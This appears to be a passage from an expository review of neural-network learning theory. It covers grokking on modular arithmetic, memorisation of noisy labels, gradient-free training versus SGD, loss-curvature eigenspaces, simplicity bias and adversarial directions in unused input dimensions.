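In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (May 2026), Liu and Lu trained two-layer ReLU networks with up to 4,097 hidden neurons on half of the addition table modulo 113. They replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones and tested the networks on correct answers. Once a network was large enough to fit every training answer, increasing its size further generally improved its test accuracy.

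With 80% of the answers corrupted, the networks fitted the wrong answers and predicted new sums poorly, but they had also learned the rule. For each neuron, Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in its output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. The filtered network was almost perfect on new sums, and the discarded parts could reproduce most of the wrong answers.

Designing the filter requires knowing that waves solve the problem, but the filter doesn't supply the rule itself. A wave helps only if its phases for the two input numbers add up to its phase for the answer. Liu and Lu found that the phases had this relation, which the filter could not have created because it leaves phases unchanged.

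*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) builds idealised networks from the phases of trained ones. With heavy label noise, a rebuilt network reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the original. Rebuilding also worked fairly well on networks that had fitted their training set but did not yet generalise. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens a rule that is already present. That may be too strong, because the rebuilding adds the correct wave shape and takes only the phases from training.

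Liu and Lu also tried to divide whole neurons into a generalising group and a memorising group. They ranked the neurons by how closely each one's output weights followed a single frequency, and separately by the largest effect each could have on the output. They then looked for the set of top-ranked neurons with the best accuracy on held-out sums, and for the smallest set of bottom-ranked neurons that could still fit the wrong answers. In wide enough networks, the two sets did not overlap.

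Splitting the neurons into groups only partly separated the rule from the exceptions. Keeping only the generalising group improved accuracy, especially when few answers were corrupted, but much less than filtering the frequencies of the whole network did. Filtering the generalising group alone also did worse than filtering every neuron, so the neurons left out must have carried part of the rule. The rule and the exceptions have different frequencies, much as signal and noise have different directions in the XOR networks, but many neurons contain both.

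### Why wrong answers can come first

Liu and Lu's networks began to fit wrong answers slightly sooner than correct ones. Arpit and colleagues, and Baygorrea and Gomes, found the opposite on images, although Liu and Lu also saw wrong labels fitted sooner early in training on MNIST when they used the whole training set at every step.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) attributes the head start to coincidences in the table. In a correct table, no answer appears more than once in the same row, so the weights for one input number cannot favour an answer without working against the other examples in the row. Random answers can repeat within a row. With half of the table modulo 113 and 80% corruption, each row contains about 45 wrong answers, and about nine pairs of them match by chance. Raising the score of a repeated answer throughout the row helps to fit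 both examples in the pair.

The same analysis explains why the rule takes the form of waves. Increasing a by 1 shifts a row of the table by one place, and waves are the patterns that such a shift changes only in phase. While the weights are small, the equations for training therefore separate into an independent set for each frequency. Suppose that a neuron's two sets of input weights and its output weights all have a component of size s at some frequency, with matching phases. Then s changes at the rate

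Cs² − λs,

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C depends on the data. The component grows if s is above λ/C and shrinks if it is below. Growth also accelerates, so the frequency with the best start soon dominates the neuron. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise finds that the winner depends on the initial sizes and on how well the phases match. Corrupting a fraction r of the answers multiplies C by about 1 − r, which raises the threshold.

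Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the table with r = 0.1 and varied only the weight decay.

| Weight decay λ | Correct training answers | Corrupted training answers | New sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fitted | fitted | 0% |
| 0.0001 | almost all fitted | almost all fitted | almost 100% |
| 0.0005 | fitted | forgotten | good accuracy |
| 0.001 | not learned | not learned | not learned |

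Networks trained on the same data therefore either only memorised the answers, learned the rule and its exceptions, learned the rule alone, or learned nothing. The equations hold only for small weights and describe the start of training better than the end.

### How large a network must be to grok

A network can memorise before it generalises only if it has enough capacity to store the training answers. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured this capacity by adapting a method from research on language models. They trained small transformers on random labels and calculated how many bits of label information the predictions contained. The maximum rose by about 0.785 bits for each additional parameter.

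Half of the division table modulo 113 contains 6,328 examples. Each answer takes about 6.85 bits in the encoding used, so the answers total about 43,300 bits, and memorising them should take about 55,000 parameters. But transformers with clearly more capacity than that still learned division without memorising the answers first.

Speed mattered as well as capacity. Song and Ye measured how long each transformer took to learn division and how long it took to fit the same amount of random data. Larger networks did both faster, but the speed-up was greater on random data. By the fitted formula, a network takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise data that fill half of its capacity, but only about 37 if they fill a tenth. Grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than learning the rule.

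Across ten primes, this crossing point predicted the order of the observed starting sizes almost perfectly, but the actual sizes were typically about 32% smaller than predicted. Song and Ye also predicted that above a prime of about 168, no size of transformer would grok in every run. They found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The predictions need recalibrating for other training settings, and the time to learn the rule may include some time spent memorising.

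### What a delay can and cannot show

Delayed generalisation, or grokking, shows that training kept changing a network's predictions on new inputs after the network had fitted the training set, but not that the network learned new features. Xu, Vardi and Safran proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a linear model with fixed features and weight decay. Their proof was the first to cover the whole sequence of early fitting, a long failure to generalise and eventual generalisation.

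The model has m fixed features and is trained on n examples, where n is much smaller than m. Its starting weights are random. Gradient descent quickly corrects the part of the weights that affects predictions on the training set. The other part has no effect on those predictions but distorts predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay shrinks it, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient.

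With m = 1,000, n = 100, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, random Gaussian features and a target that is always zero, this calculation gives a training error below 0.01 within about 400 steps, while the test error takes about 22,500 steps to fall that far. If λ is ten times smaller, the test error takes about ten times longer and the time for the training error barely changes. The model learns nothing new during the delay and only loses what remains of its random start.

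The theorem assumes correct labels and a target that the fixed features can represent, so it does not show that random features could learn modular addition from part of the addition table. Other work also distinguishes the delay from feature learning in neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression and induced it on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant input dimensions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images and language and eliminated it on arithmetic, which suggests that the delay depends heavily on the training set-up.

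The absence of a delay does not rule out feature learning either, since Song and Ye's smaller transformers learned division without one. Finding out what a network has learned requires looking inside it or changing it, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed frequencies.

Even a model with fixed features can generalise without a delay. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (September 2026), Kam, Bessafi and Cadet gave a linear model ready-made Fourier features for subtraction modulo 97 and trained it on 3,763 of the 9,409 pairs. One of the supplied frequency combinations matched the rule exactly. With 1,089 active features, the model reached 100% accuracy on withheld pairs without a delay. Accuracy peaked at 91% with 2,401 features and at 18.5% with 4,225, and longer training did not help.

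The extra features are unrelated to the rule over the whole table, but they overlap with it in a limited sample. Training with weight decay then settles on a permanently wrong solution that divides the weight among them. This is consistent with the theorem of Xu, Vardi and Safran, which requires sufficiently small weight decay. Kam and colleagues used only λ = 0.01 and expect the delay to return as λ approaches zero.

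## Networks with fixed features or trained without gradient descent

Most explanations so far follow gradient descent step by step. A rival view attributes good predictions mainly to the architecture, meaning the network's layers, connections and activation functions. Many weight settings compute the same function, and a simple function may have far more of them than a complicated one. If so, most settings that fit the training data also predict new cases well, and almost any method of finding one will work. Researchers call this the *volume hypothesis* because it compares how much of the space of possible weights good and bad solutions fill.

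The hypothesis may also explain why more data helps. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) proposes that the solutions found with a large training set also exist for a small one, but that worse solutions occupy more of the parameter space when the training set is small.

### Guessing until the network fits

The most direct test is to train without gradients. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) does this with "guess and check", which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly.

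Chiang and colleagues applied it to LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters. They used 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and 10,000 test examples. Some parameter settings fit the training images but misclassified all 10,000 test examples. Yet the guessed networks did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a similar training loss.

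The experiments are small because guessing is slow. A random labelling matches 16 two-class labels with probability 1 in 65,536, and 32 labels with probability 1 in 4.3 billion. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free methods, such as changing one weight at a time, and again got accuracy similar to SGD's. They acknowledge that these methods do not test the volume hypothesis directly.

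The condition "with a similar training loss" matters a great deal, because most guessed networks have a fairly high loss, and SGD does much better than guessing without that condition. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) also found that the comparison depends on the starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guessing 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing did no better than before.

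Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. SGD then nearly stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the examples. The scale of the weights does not affect guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by a positive number does not change the predicted class.

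Increasing width made networks trained by SGD more accurate but made little difference to those found by guessing. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helped guessing too, but Peleg and Hein argue that their way of normalising the loss is not comparable between widths. Extra depth reduced accuracy by similar amounts for both methods, so the architecture seems to cause that effect.

On these two digits, the architecture raises accuracy from 50% (chance) to about 83%, and well-initialised SGD cuts the error from 17.2% to 3.7%. This comparison uses only sixteen images, and the balance between architecture and SGD could be different with thousands.

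### Do SGD and random sampling find the same functions?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated the result of guessing instead of carrying it out, which let them use a much larger training set. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They repeated this a million times from different random starts, stopping each run once the network fitted its training set.

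They then recorded how each network labelled 100 test images, and counted two networks as the same function if all 100 labels agreed. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible labellings, and more than half of them contain between 47 and 53 errors. SGD found a tiny fraction of the possible labellings, and a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of its runs.

For comparison, they estimated how often each function would appear if one drew random weights and kept only the networks that fitted the training set. This distribution is the Bayesian posterior. Random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so they approximated the posterior with a *Gaussian process*, which describes random networks of infinite width.

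The same few tens of functions made up 90% of both distributions, and their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of SGD runs. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. They conclude that the architecture is the main source of good generalisation and that the optimiser makes smaller adjustments.

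But the Gaussian process is a kernel method with fixed features, so the experiment shows that SGD behaves much like a fixed-feature model on a task where fixed features work well. The agreement cannot hold for every task, because kernels need on the order of d² examples to learn XOR hidden among irrelevant inputs, while gradient descent needs only about d. A network of finite width may also have a different posterior from an infinitely wide one.

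### Why a simple function fills more space

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that random fits can generalise in networks of finite width. It considers ReLU networks with L layers of m neurons and every weight between −M and M. The learner picks weights uniformly at random from all settings that reproduce the n training labels to within a small tolerance. This is infeasible in practice, but it has no bias towards simple solutions, so any generalisation must come from the architecture.

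Suppose a smaller network, with width m₀ and depth L₀, can closely approximate the true function. Madhow and Wang proved that the random network is then wrong by more than the tolerance on at most a fraction of order

m₀L₀ · mL / n

of new inputs, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows with the input dimension. For a large network with m = 1,000 and L = 10, and a small one with m₀ = 10 and L₀ = 2, the numerator is 200,000. The large network has about ten million weights, so the guarantee can become useful with far fewer examples than weights.

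The proof builds many copies of the small network inside the large one. Madhow and Wang call these copies "deep lifts". In each copy, ten neurons per layer reproduce the small network's computation, and strongly negative biases keep the outputs of the other 990 at zero, so the weights leading out of those 990 can take any value. Of the million weights between two layers, only the 10,000 leading out of the ten working neurons have to stay close to particular values.

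The copies fill about q^(−m₀mL) of the weight space, where q measures how precisely the restricted weights must be set. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is below e^(−tn). Once tn is well above m₀mL·log q, good fits fill much more space than bad ones. The factor L₀ in the bound comes from log q, because small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer. Buzaglo and colleagues avoided this difficulty in an earlier proof, from 2024, by allowing only a discrete set of weight values.

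Wrong labels complicate the argument because a small network that computes the true function no longer fits the training set. Madhow and Wang solve this with a "memorization gadget". For each mislabelled example, four ReLU neurons form a flat-topped bump along the first input coordinate, narrow enough to miss every other training example. The bump adds the difference between the wrong label and the right one. Spreading the bumps over all the layers limits the extra width needed. The combined network fits every label but still gives the right answer on most new inputs, so the counting argument can start from it.

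The gadget exists only in the proof. Madhow and Wang do not expect a randomly chosen network to contain such bumps, though the construction shows that there is enough room for good solutions that also memorise. With a fraction r of the labels corrupted, the bound becomes of order

L₀m · (m₀L/n + r).

The second term does not shrink with more data. For a network of width 1,000, the bound is useful only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. It therefore falls far short of showing that the overfitting is benign at the noise rates used in the experiments on images or XOR clusters.

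### A case where guessing fails

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, gave what they believe is the first proof that guessing can do worse than gradient descent. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements by writing it as a product of weight matrices. Their experiments used 15 measurements of a rank-one matrix with 25 entries.

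As width increases with the number of measurements fixed, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. The entries of the product become more like independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting the measured part doesn't help predict the rest. Gradient descent from small weights recovered the matrix at every width tested, and an earlier theorem guarantees this for two layers without an activation function.

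Depth had the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for rank-one targets, guessing becomes almost perfect as depth grows, because a product of many random matrices is nearly rank one. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, however, extra depth made guessing worse, so an architecture's bias evidently helps only if it suits the task.

The failure at large width is consistent with *Deep lifts*, whose bound also gets worse as the network widens unless n grows too. Alexander and colleagues' theorem on width also excludes the ReLU, because it requires an activation function that changes sign when its input does.

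### Input feature selection

A network whose weights are sampled at random can still have non-random features. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, studied this with *Langevin training*, which is gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. As in Rubin and colleagues' work on modular addition, the distribution of the weights eventually converges to a Bayesian posterior.

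Göring, Nam and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons on inputs of 35 signs, each +1 or −1, with the product of the first four as the label. Above a critical number of examples, nine of the neurons became strongly correlated with the label. In these nine, the weights on the four relevant inputs were much larger than those on the other 31. They call this *input feature selection*.

They explain it by feedback between the neurons. A neuron that matches the target slightly better than the others receives a larger gradient, so its match improves further. This shrinks the network's remaining error, which weakens the gradient for all the other neurons, and weight decay keeps their weights small. As a result, a few neurons account for most of the network's fit to the target.

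The standard simplification, called *mean-field theory*, replaces the individual influences of other neurons on a given neuron with their average. Every neuron then follows the same probability distribution, so the theory cannot describe one neuron specialising because another has not. It predicts roughly when feature learning begins, but the test error it predicts falls much too slowly afterwards.

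Göring, Nam and colleagues corrected this by giving each input coordinate its own penalty on large weights. The penalty is roughly one divided by the average squared weight on that coordinate, so it is smaller for inputs that the network already uses. With this change, the theory closely matched the test error of the trained networks over a range of data sizes and noise levels.

The change also removes a dependence on the input dimension d. If k inputs determine the label, the largest noise variance at which learning can begin is of order 1/√(dk) in the standard theory and 1/√k in the corrected one. With d = 10,000, the standard theory's limit is about a hundred times lower. The calculation assumes unlimited data and a slight initial advantage for the relevant inputs. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data*, attribute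 the gap between networks and kernels on such tasks to this mechanism alone. A kernel needs on the order of dᵏ examples because it cannot change how much each input counts.

Langevin training uses gradients to reach the posterior, but the posterior depends only on the architecture, the prior, the data and the noise level. Sampling from it without gradients would produce the same specialised neurons. In the usual infinite-width limit, the hidden weights return to their random prior, so this effect is absent from the Gaussian process of Mingard and colleagues. A finite-width network can therefore learn features without any special bias from gradient descent.

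### When learned features make images harder

Selecting a few directions works well when only a few directions matter, but Petrini and Vanden-Eijnden found that it can work poorly for photographs. They trained fully connected networks of width 1,000 on three image data sets, averaged the predictions over several random starts, and compared them with the exact tangent kernel. The kernel, with its fixed features, made fewer errors.

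Their explanation starts from the shape of a ReLU network's output, which has a crease wherever a neuron switches on or off. With fixed features, the neurons point in all directions and their many small creases blend into a fairly smooth function. Feature learning gathers the neurons into at most about n directions, which leaves sharper creases. This does harm if the correct answer varies smoothly in directions that a few neurons cannot represent well.

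For very smooth targets on a sphere, they derived how fast the error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. In five dimensions, the error is proportional to n^(−2.5) with the tangent kernel and n^(−1.75) with feature learning, so ten times as much data divides it by about 316 with the kernel but only about 56 with feature learning. The derivation is not a full proof, but simulations agreed with it. For rough targets, the error falls at the same rate with both methods.

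A slightly stretched photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so stretching it should barely change a good classifier's output. Petrini and Vanden-Eijnden deformed test images until each pixel had moved by about one position, and divided the resulting change in the output by the change from random noise of the same size. This ratio was consistently lower for the kernel than for the feature-learning network. The result supports their explanation, but it is only a correlation, because they did not test whether making a feature-learning network smoother improved its accuracy.

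Modern image networks usually benefit from feature learning, so the disadvantage does not extend to image networks in general. Convolutional and pooling layers may supply some of the missing smoothness, but they can't fully explain the benefit, because many of the best networks become stable under small deformations only during training.

More recent comparisons have mixed results. Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found that learned features brought little advantage on small CIFAR-10 training sets, and Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that an intermediate strength of feature learning worked best in their tests. Göring, Nam and colleagues still list tasks that need smooth or widely distributed features as an open problem for their theory.

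### What depends on gradient descent

The strongest evidence that gradient descent matters comes from cases where the result changes even though the architecture and training data stay the same. Peleg and Hein raised SGD's accuracy from 83.6% to 96.3% by changing only the starting weights. The volume of good solutions cannot explain that increase, or why extra width helped SGD but not guessing.

The order in which a network learns also depends on the training method. On MNIST with wrong labels, Baygorrea and Gomes's networks were most accurate before they memorised the errors. Guess and check accepts only networks that fit every label, so it would reject these early networks. It would also reject networks that have so far learned only a misleading cue, because the cue gives the wrong answer on some training examples.

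The architecture alone can explain why guessed networks do much better than chance and why guessing works in deep matrix products. Other findings are compatible with both views. Neurons that concentrate on the relevant inputs appear in ordinary training and in the Bayesian posterior. Gradient descent on XOR clusters combines a general rule with memorised exceptions, and *Deep lifts* shows that such combinations can also fill a substantial part of the weight space. Grokking doesn't distinguish between the views either, because it occurs even in ridge regression with fixed features.

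Random sampling is impractical for training, even where it would generalise just as well as gradient descent. Randomly guessed labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would all be correct with probability 10^(−50,000), whereas gradient descent fits all the images within an ordinary training run.

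## Signal and noise directions in trained networks

Most of the toy problems assume that a few input directions determine the label and that the rest are noise. For a network trained on photographs, researchers have to look for such directions after training. Some study the weights, where a few directions among thousands or millions stand out by the curvature of the loss. Others study the inputs by replacing part of an example and checking whether the prediction changes.

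### Where the loss curves most

The *Hessian* of the loss is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. Moving the weights a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h changes the loss by about ht²/2, plus the change due to the slope. The *gradient matrix* is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the examples, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. Each of its eigenvalues is the average squared slope of the single-example losses along the corresponding eigenvector.

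In trained classifiers, almost all eigenvalues of the Hessian are close to zero and a few are much larger. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that the number of large eigenvalues equals the number of classes, and that the gradient soon lies mostly along their eigenvectors. The paper suggested that learning may happen in this small subspace.

In *High-Dimensional SGD Aligns with Emerging Outlier Eigenspaces*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for XOR clusters. The cluster centres have length 1, the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and each training step uses a new example. The network has two layers, at least four ReLU neurons and some weight decay. If σ is small enough, then after a number of steps proportional to d, each neuron's weight vector lies almost entirely in the plane spanned by μ₁ and μ₂. The two leading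 eigenvectors of that neuron's block of the Hessian also lie nearly in that plane, as do those of its block of the gradient matrix.

A short calculation shows where the two large eigenvalues come from. On any example, the gradient for a neuron's weights is a multiple of the input x. If we ignore the differences between these multiples, the gradient matrix is proportional to the average of xxᵀ, which is

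(μ₁μ₁ᵀ + μ₂μ₂ᵀ)/2 + σ²I,

where I is the identity matrix. Its eigenvalues are 1/2 + σ² along the two centres and σ² in every other direction. With d = 1,000 and σ² = 0.1, as in the paper's simulations, they are 0.6 and 0.1. The noise vector is about ten times as long as a centre, but it is spread over a thousand directions.

If the network learns to recognise all four clusters, its output weights align with four leading eigenvectors, one for each cluster. In a wide network, the four large eigenvalues that correspond to these eigenvectors emerge only during training, as the hidden neurons turn towards the cluster centres. Training sometimes gets stuck when the network recognises only one, two or three clusters. Only that many large eigenvalues then appear, and the output weights still align with their eigenvectors. Alignment therefore does not show that training has succeeded, but the number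 of large eigenvalues could, and Ben Arous and colleagues suggest using that number to decide when to stop training.

The theorem covers matrices computed from fresh examples; for matrices computed from the training examples, the XOR result rests on simulations. Since no example is used twice, the theorem also can't be used to locate memorised noise. In *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025) later derived exact formulas for the eigenvalues at any fixed noise level and any fixed ratio of examples to dimensions, in the limit where both the number of examples and the number of dimensions are large. For a linear classifier, they proved that large eigenvalues always appear when the signal-to-noise ratio is above a threshold.

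### Learning outside the steepest directions

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested whether ordinary networks learn in the subspace of large eigenvalues. They trained a perceptron on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Once the gradient lay almost entirely in the leading directions (one per class), keeping only the part of each update in those directions stopped the loss from falling. When they instead removed that part and kept the small remainder, the loss fell as fast as in normal training.

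Song and colleagues explain this with a loss shaped like a narrow valley, L = (1000u² + v²)/2. At u = 0.01 and v = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely across the valley, but most of the remaining loss comes from v, the position along the valley. Random sampling of examples keeps pushing the weights up the steep sides, and the gradient step then mostly undoes the push. When they switched to the whole training set at every step, which removes the randomness, the gradient's alignment with the leading directions vanished almost at once.

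This removes one of the main reasons to believe that real networks learn in a few steep directions. It doesn't contradict the theorem on XOR clusters, because that theorem is about the final weights, not the direction of the gradient.

The answer also depends on how one chooses the directions. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) left out the leading Hessian directions from the start of training. Accuracy on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images often matched or exceeded that of normal training, though larger step sizes often made the loss diverge. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) classified directions by how a small change in the starting weights affects the trained weights. Along most directions, training barely alters this change. Training confined to these directions needed about 4,000 of them to succeed, whereas 300 to 1,000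 of the others were enough.

### Swapping parts of two inputs

A more direct test is to change the input and see how the prediction changes. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) builds a mixed input from the part of one input, x, that lies inside a low-dimensional subspace and the part of another, x′, that lies outside it. If the network relies only on the subspace, it should give the mixed input the same label as x.

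They passed each image through a ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and used its 2,048 output features as inputs instead of pixels. They then trained a network with one hidden layer on those features and took the subspace spanned by the leading directions of its first-layer weights. Finally, they trained a second network on the same data with that subspace removed.

| Data set | Dimensions of the subspace | Predictions changed by swapping the part outside | Predictions changed by swapping the part inside | Accuracy of the first network | Accuracy of the second network |
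|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 6% | 47% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 12% | 90% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 7% | 36% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 5% | 45% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13% | nearly 100% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, Waterbirds has images of land and water birds against different backgrounds, and MNIST-CIFAR joins a digit to a photograph. With two equally common classes, two random inputs have the same label half the time, so swapping the part that decides the prediction can change only about 50% of predictions, and the 47% in the first row is close to that maximum.

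The first networks' outputs depended almost entirely on the small subspace, but the second networks did nearly as well without it on every data set except ten-class Imagenette. The directions that a network does not use can therefore contain a lot of useful information. The two networks' mistakes also differed more than those of two networks trained independently on the full features, and averaging their outputs made predictions more robust to the random noise that Morwani and colleagues added to the features.

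We can't conclude that the second network used a different part of the image. On MNIST-CIFAR, for example, removing one of 2,048 directions may leave other traces of the digit that the second network could have relied on.

Morwani and colleagues also proved that an infinitely wide network can end up relying on a single input coordinate. Suppose a straight boundary on that coordinate separates the classes by a wide enough margin, while other coordinates separate them only with curved boundaries. If training converges, the final network uses only the first coordinate, however many of the others would also have worked. A misleading cue that easily separates the classes could therefore keep a network from using better features.

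A low-dimensional subspace can largely determine a network's output even without feature learning. In networks trained in the fixed-feature regime, the first-layer weights stayed spread over many directions, but an optimisation procedure found subspaces of 1 to 200 dimensions that largely determined the output. Inspecting the weights alone would not have revealed these subspaces.

### Features that fade late in training

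A network may also come to ignore features it responded to earlier. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied networks trained from very small starting weights on XOR-like clusters with correct labels. At first, each neuron grows at a rate that depends on how well its direction matches the labels. The neurons nearest the best directions, here the four cluster centres, soon become much larger than all the others. If training continues indefinitely, the share of the weights in any other direction tends to zero. This last result relies on an assumption about a four-neuron network, which they checked by simulation.

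They reasoned that features from the middle of training might therefore transfer best to a new task. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on images that each showed a digit above a photograph. In training, each digit appeared with the same class of photograph, so the digit alone was enough to predict the label. They then paired digits and photographs at random and fitted a linear classifier to the network's last-layer features to predict the photograph's class.

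The linear classifier reached at most about 45% accuracy, whereas a network trained on the photographs alone reached about 90%. With a light penalty on large weights, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without the penalty it did not fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times as large. Information about the photographs had evidently become faint compared with the digits but had not disappeared. The experiment supports stopping training early when a network will be reused on another task, but the gain depends on how one fits the new classifier.

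### Directions the data never use

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) considered inputs that have no component in ℓ of the d dimensions. The gradient for a first-layer neuron is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so it has no component in those ℓ dimensions either. Without weight decay, the first-layer weights in those dimensions keep their random starting values throughout training.

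These leftover weights have no effect on the training set, or on test examples from the same subspace. They matter only if someone moves an input out of the subspace. With standard starting weights and fixed output weights of ±1/√m, the slope of the output in the unused directions is about

√((k/m)·(ℓ/d)),

where k is the number of neurons that fire on the input. If half the neurons fire and half the dimensions are unused, the slope is about 0.5. For d = 10,000, an input with coordinates of about 1 has a length of around 100. If the output on it is 5, a straight-line estimate is that a shift of length 10 could bring the output to zero and change the predicted class. The shift leaves everything that distinguishes the classes untouched.

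Melamed and colleagues proved that a single direction works for all inputs in the subspace, although its sign depends on the input. The direction combines the leftover weights so that a shift one way strengthens neurons with negative output weights without strengthening those with positive ones, and the opposite shift does the reverse. The proof needs many more unused dimensions than neurons, and its bound on the size of the shift is loose. If a quarter of the neurons fire and have the required sign, and half the dimensions are unused, the bound allows a shift of up to 64 times the output, which is small compared with the input only in very high dimensions.

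Smaller starting weights reduce the problem because less of the random start remains after training. Weight decay also reduces it, just as it removed the remains of the random start in the ridge-regression model of grokking. In an experiment on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, an attacker using the unused directions had to move images further to change the prediction when the starting weights were smaller. Smaller starting weights made almost no difference to attacks within the 32 dimensions.

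### Where networks store wrong answers

Leftover weights store nothing, so finding memorised examples requires a measure of what the network's outputs depend on. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, used the *Fisher information matrix*. It is similar to the gradient matrix, except that it averages over the labels the network itself considers likely instead of the given labels:

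F = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c p(c|xᵢ) s_ic s_icᵀ.

Here p(c|xᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to class c, and s_ic is the gradient of log p(c|xᵢ) with respect to the weights. When a direction has a large eigenvalue, a small change of the weights along it substantially alters the predictions on the data set. As in the patch model, a detail of a single example affects only one of the n terms in the average, so memorised details should lie in directions with small eigenvalues.

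Bernstein and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 until it fitted every training example. In one version they added 500 images of random noise with random labels, and in another they mislabelled 10% of the photographs. They then took one layer at a time, kept only the part of its weights along the leading k eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix, and measured accuracy again.

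In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on both training and test photographs. With the same 45 directions, the network classified less than 30% of the noise images as it had been trained to. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and on noise images rose together as the number of directions increased, so no number of directions separated the two.

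Wrong labels on real photographs were harder to isolate. Near the end of the network, the method worked well only if Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled examples, which required knowing in advance which labels were wrong. The reduced network then gave many of the mislabelled photographs their true labels, far more than chance would predict. The separation weakened when they computed the matrix from the full training set, and broke down when they ranked directions across all layers at once.

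They also measured which examples contribute to each eigenvalue in the first layer. Photographs contributed most to the large eigenvalues and noise images contributed most to the small ones, but correctly and wrongly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion throughout. One reason may be that a wrong label doesn't change the image the first layer receives.

A linear model shows why removing the small eigenvalues can help, and when it can't. It has s informative features and b "barcode" features, which are random numbers that identify an example but say nothing about its label. Fitting noisy labels gives the barcodes some weight by chance. Deleting the barcodes afterwards lowers the expected squared error by the variance of the label noise multiplied by

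b/(n − s − b − 1).

With n = 1,000, s = 10 and b = 500, this factor is about 1.02, so the barcodes had added slightly more error than the variance of the label noise. In practice, one has to identify the barcodes from the eigenvalues. When barcode features have variance 1, an informative feature stands out only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(b/(n − s)), here about 1.7. Weaker features mix with the barcodes, so removing the directions with small eigenvalues also removes part of the signal.

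Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, had earlier found a similar separation in a much larger image network. They trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, and estimated the curvature with an approximation that needs less computation. In the last layer, the top 10% of directions responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labelled images as to memorised ones.

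### Checking the toy assumptions

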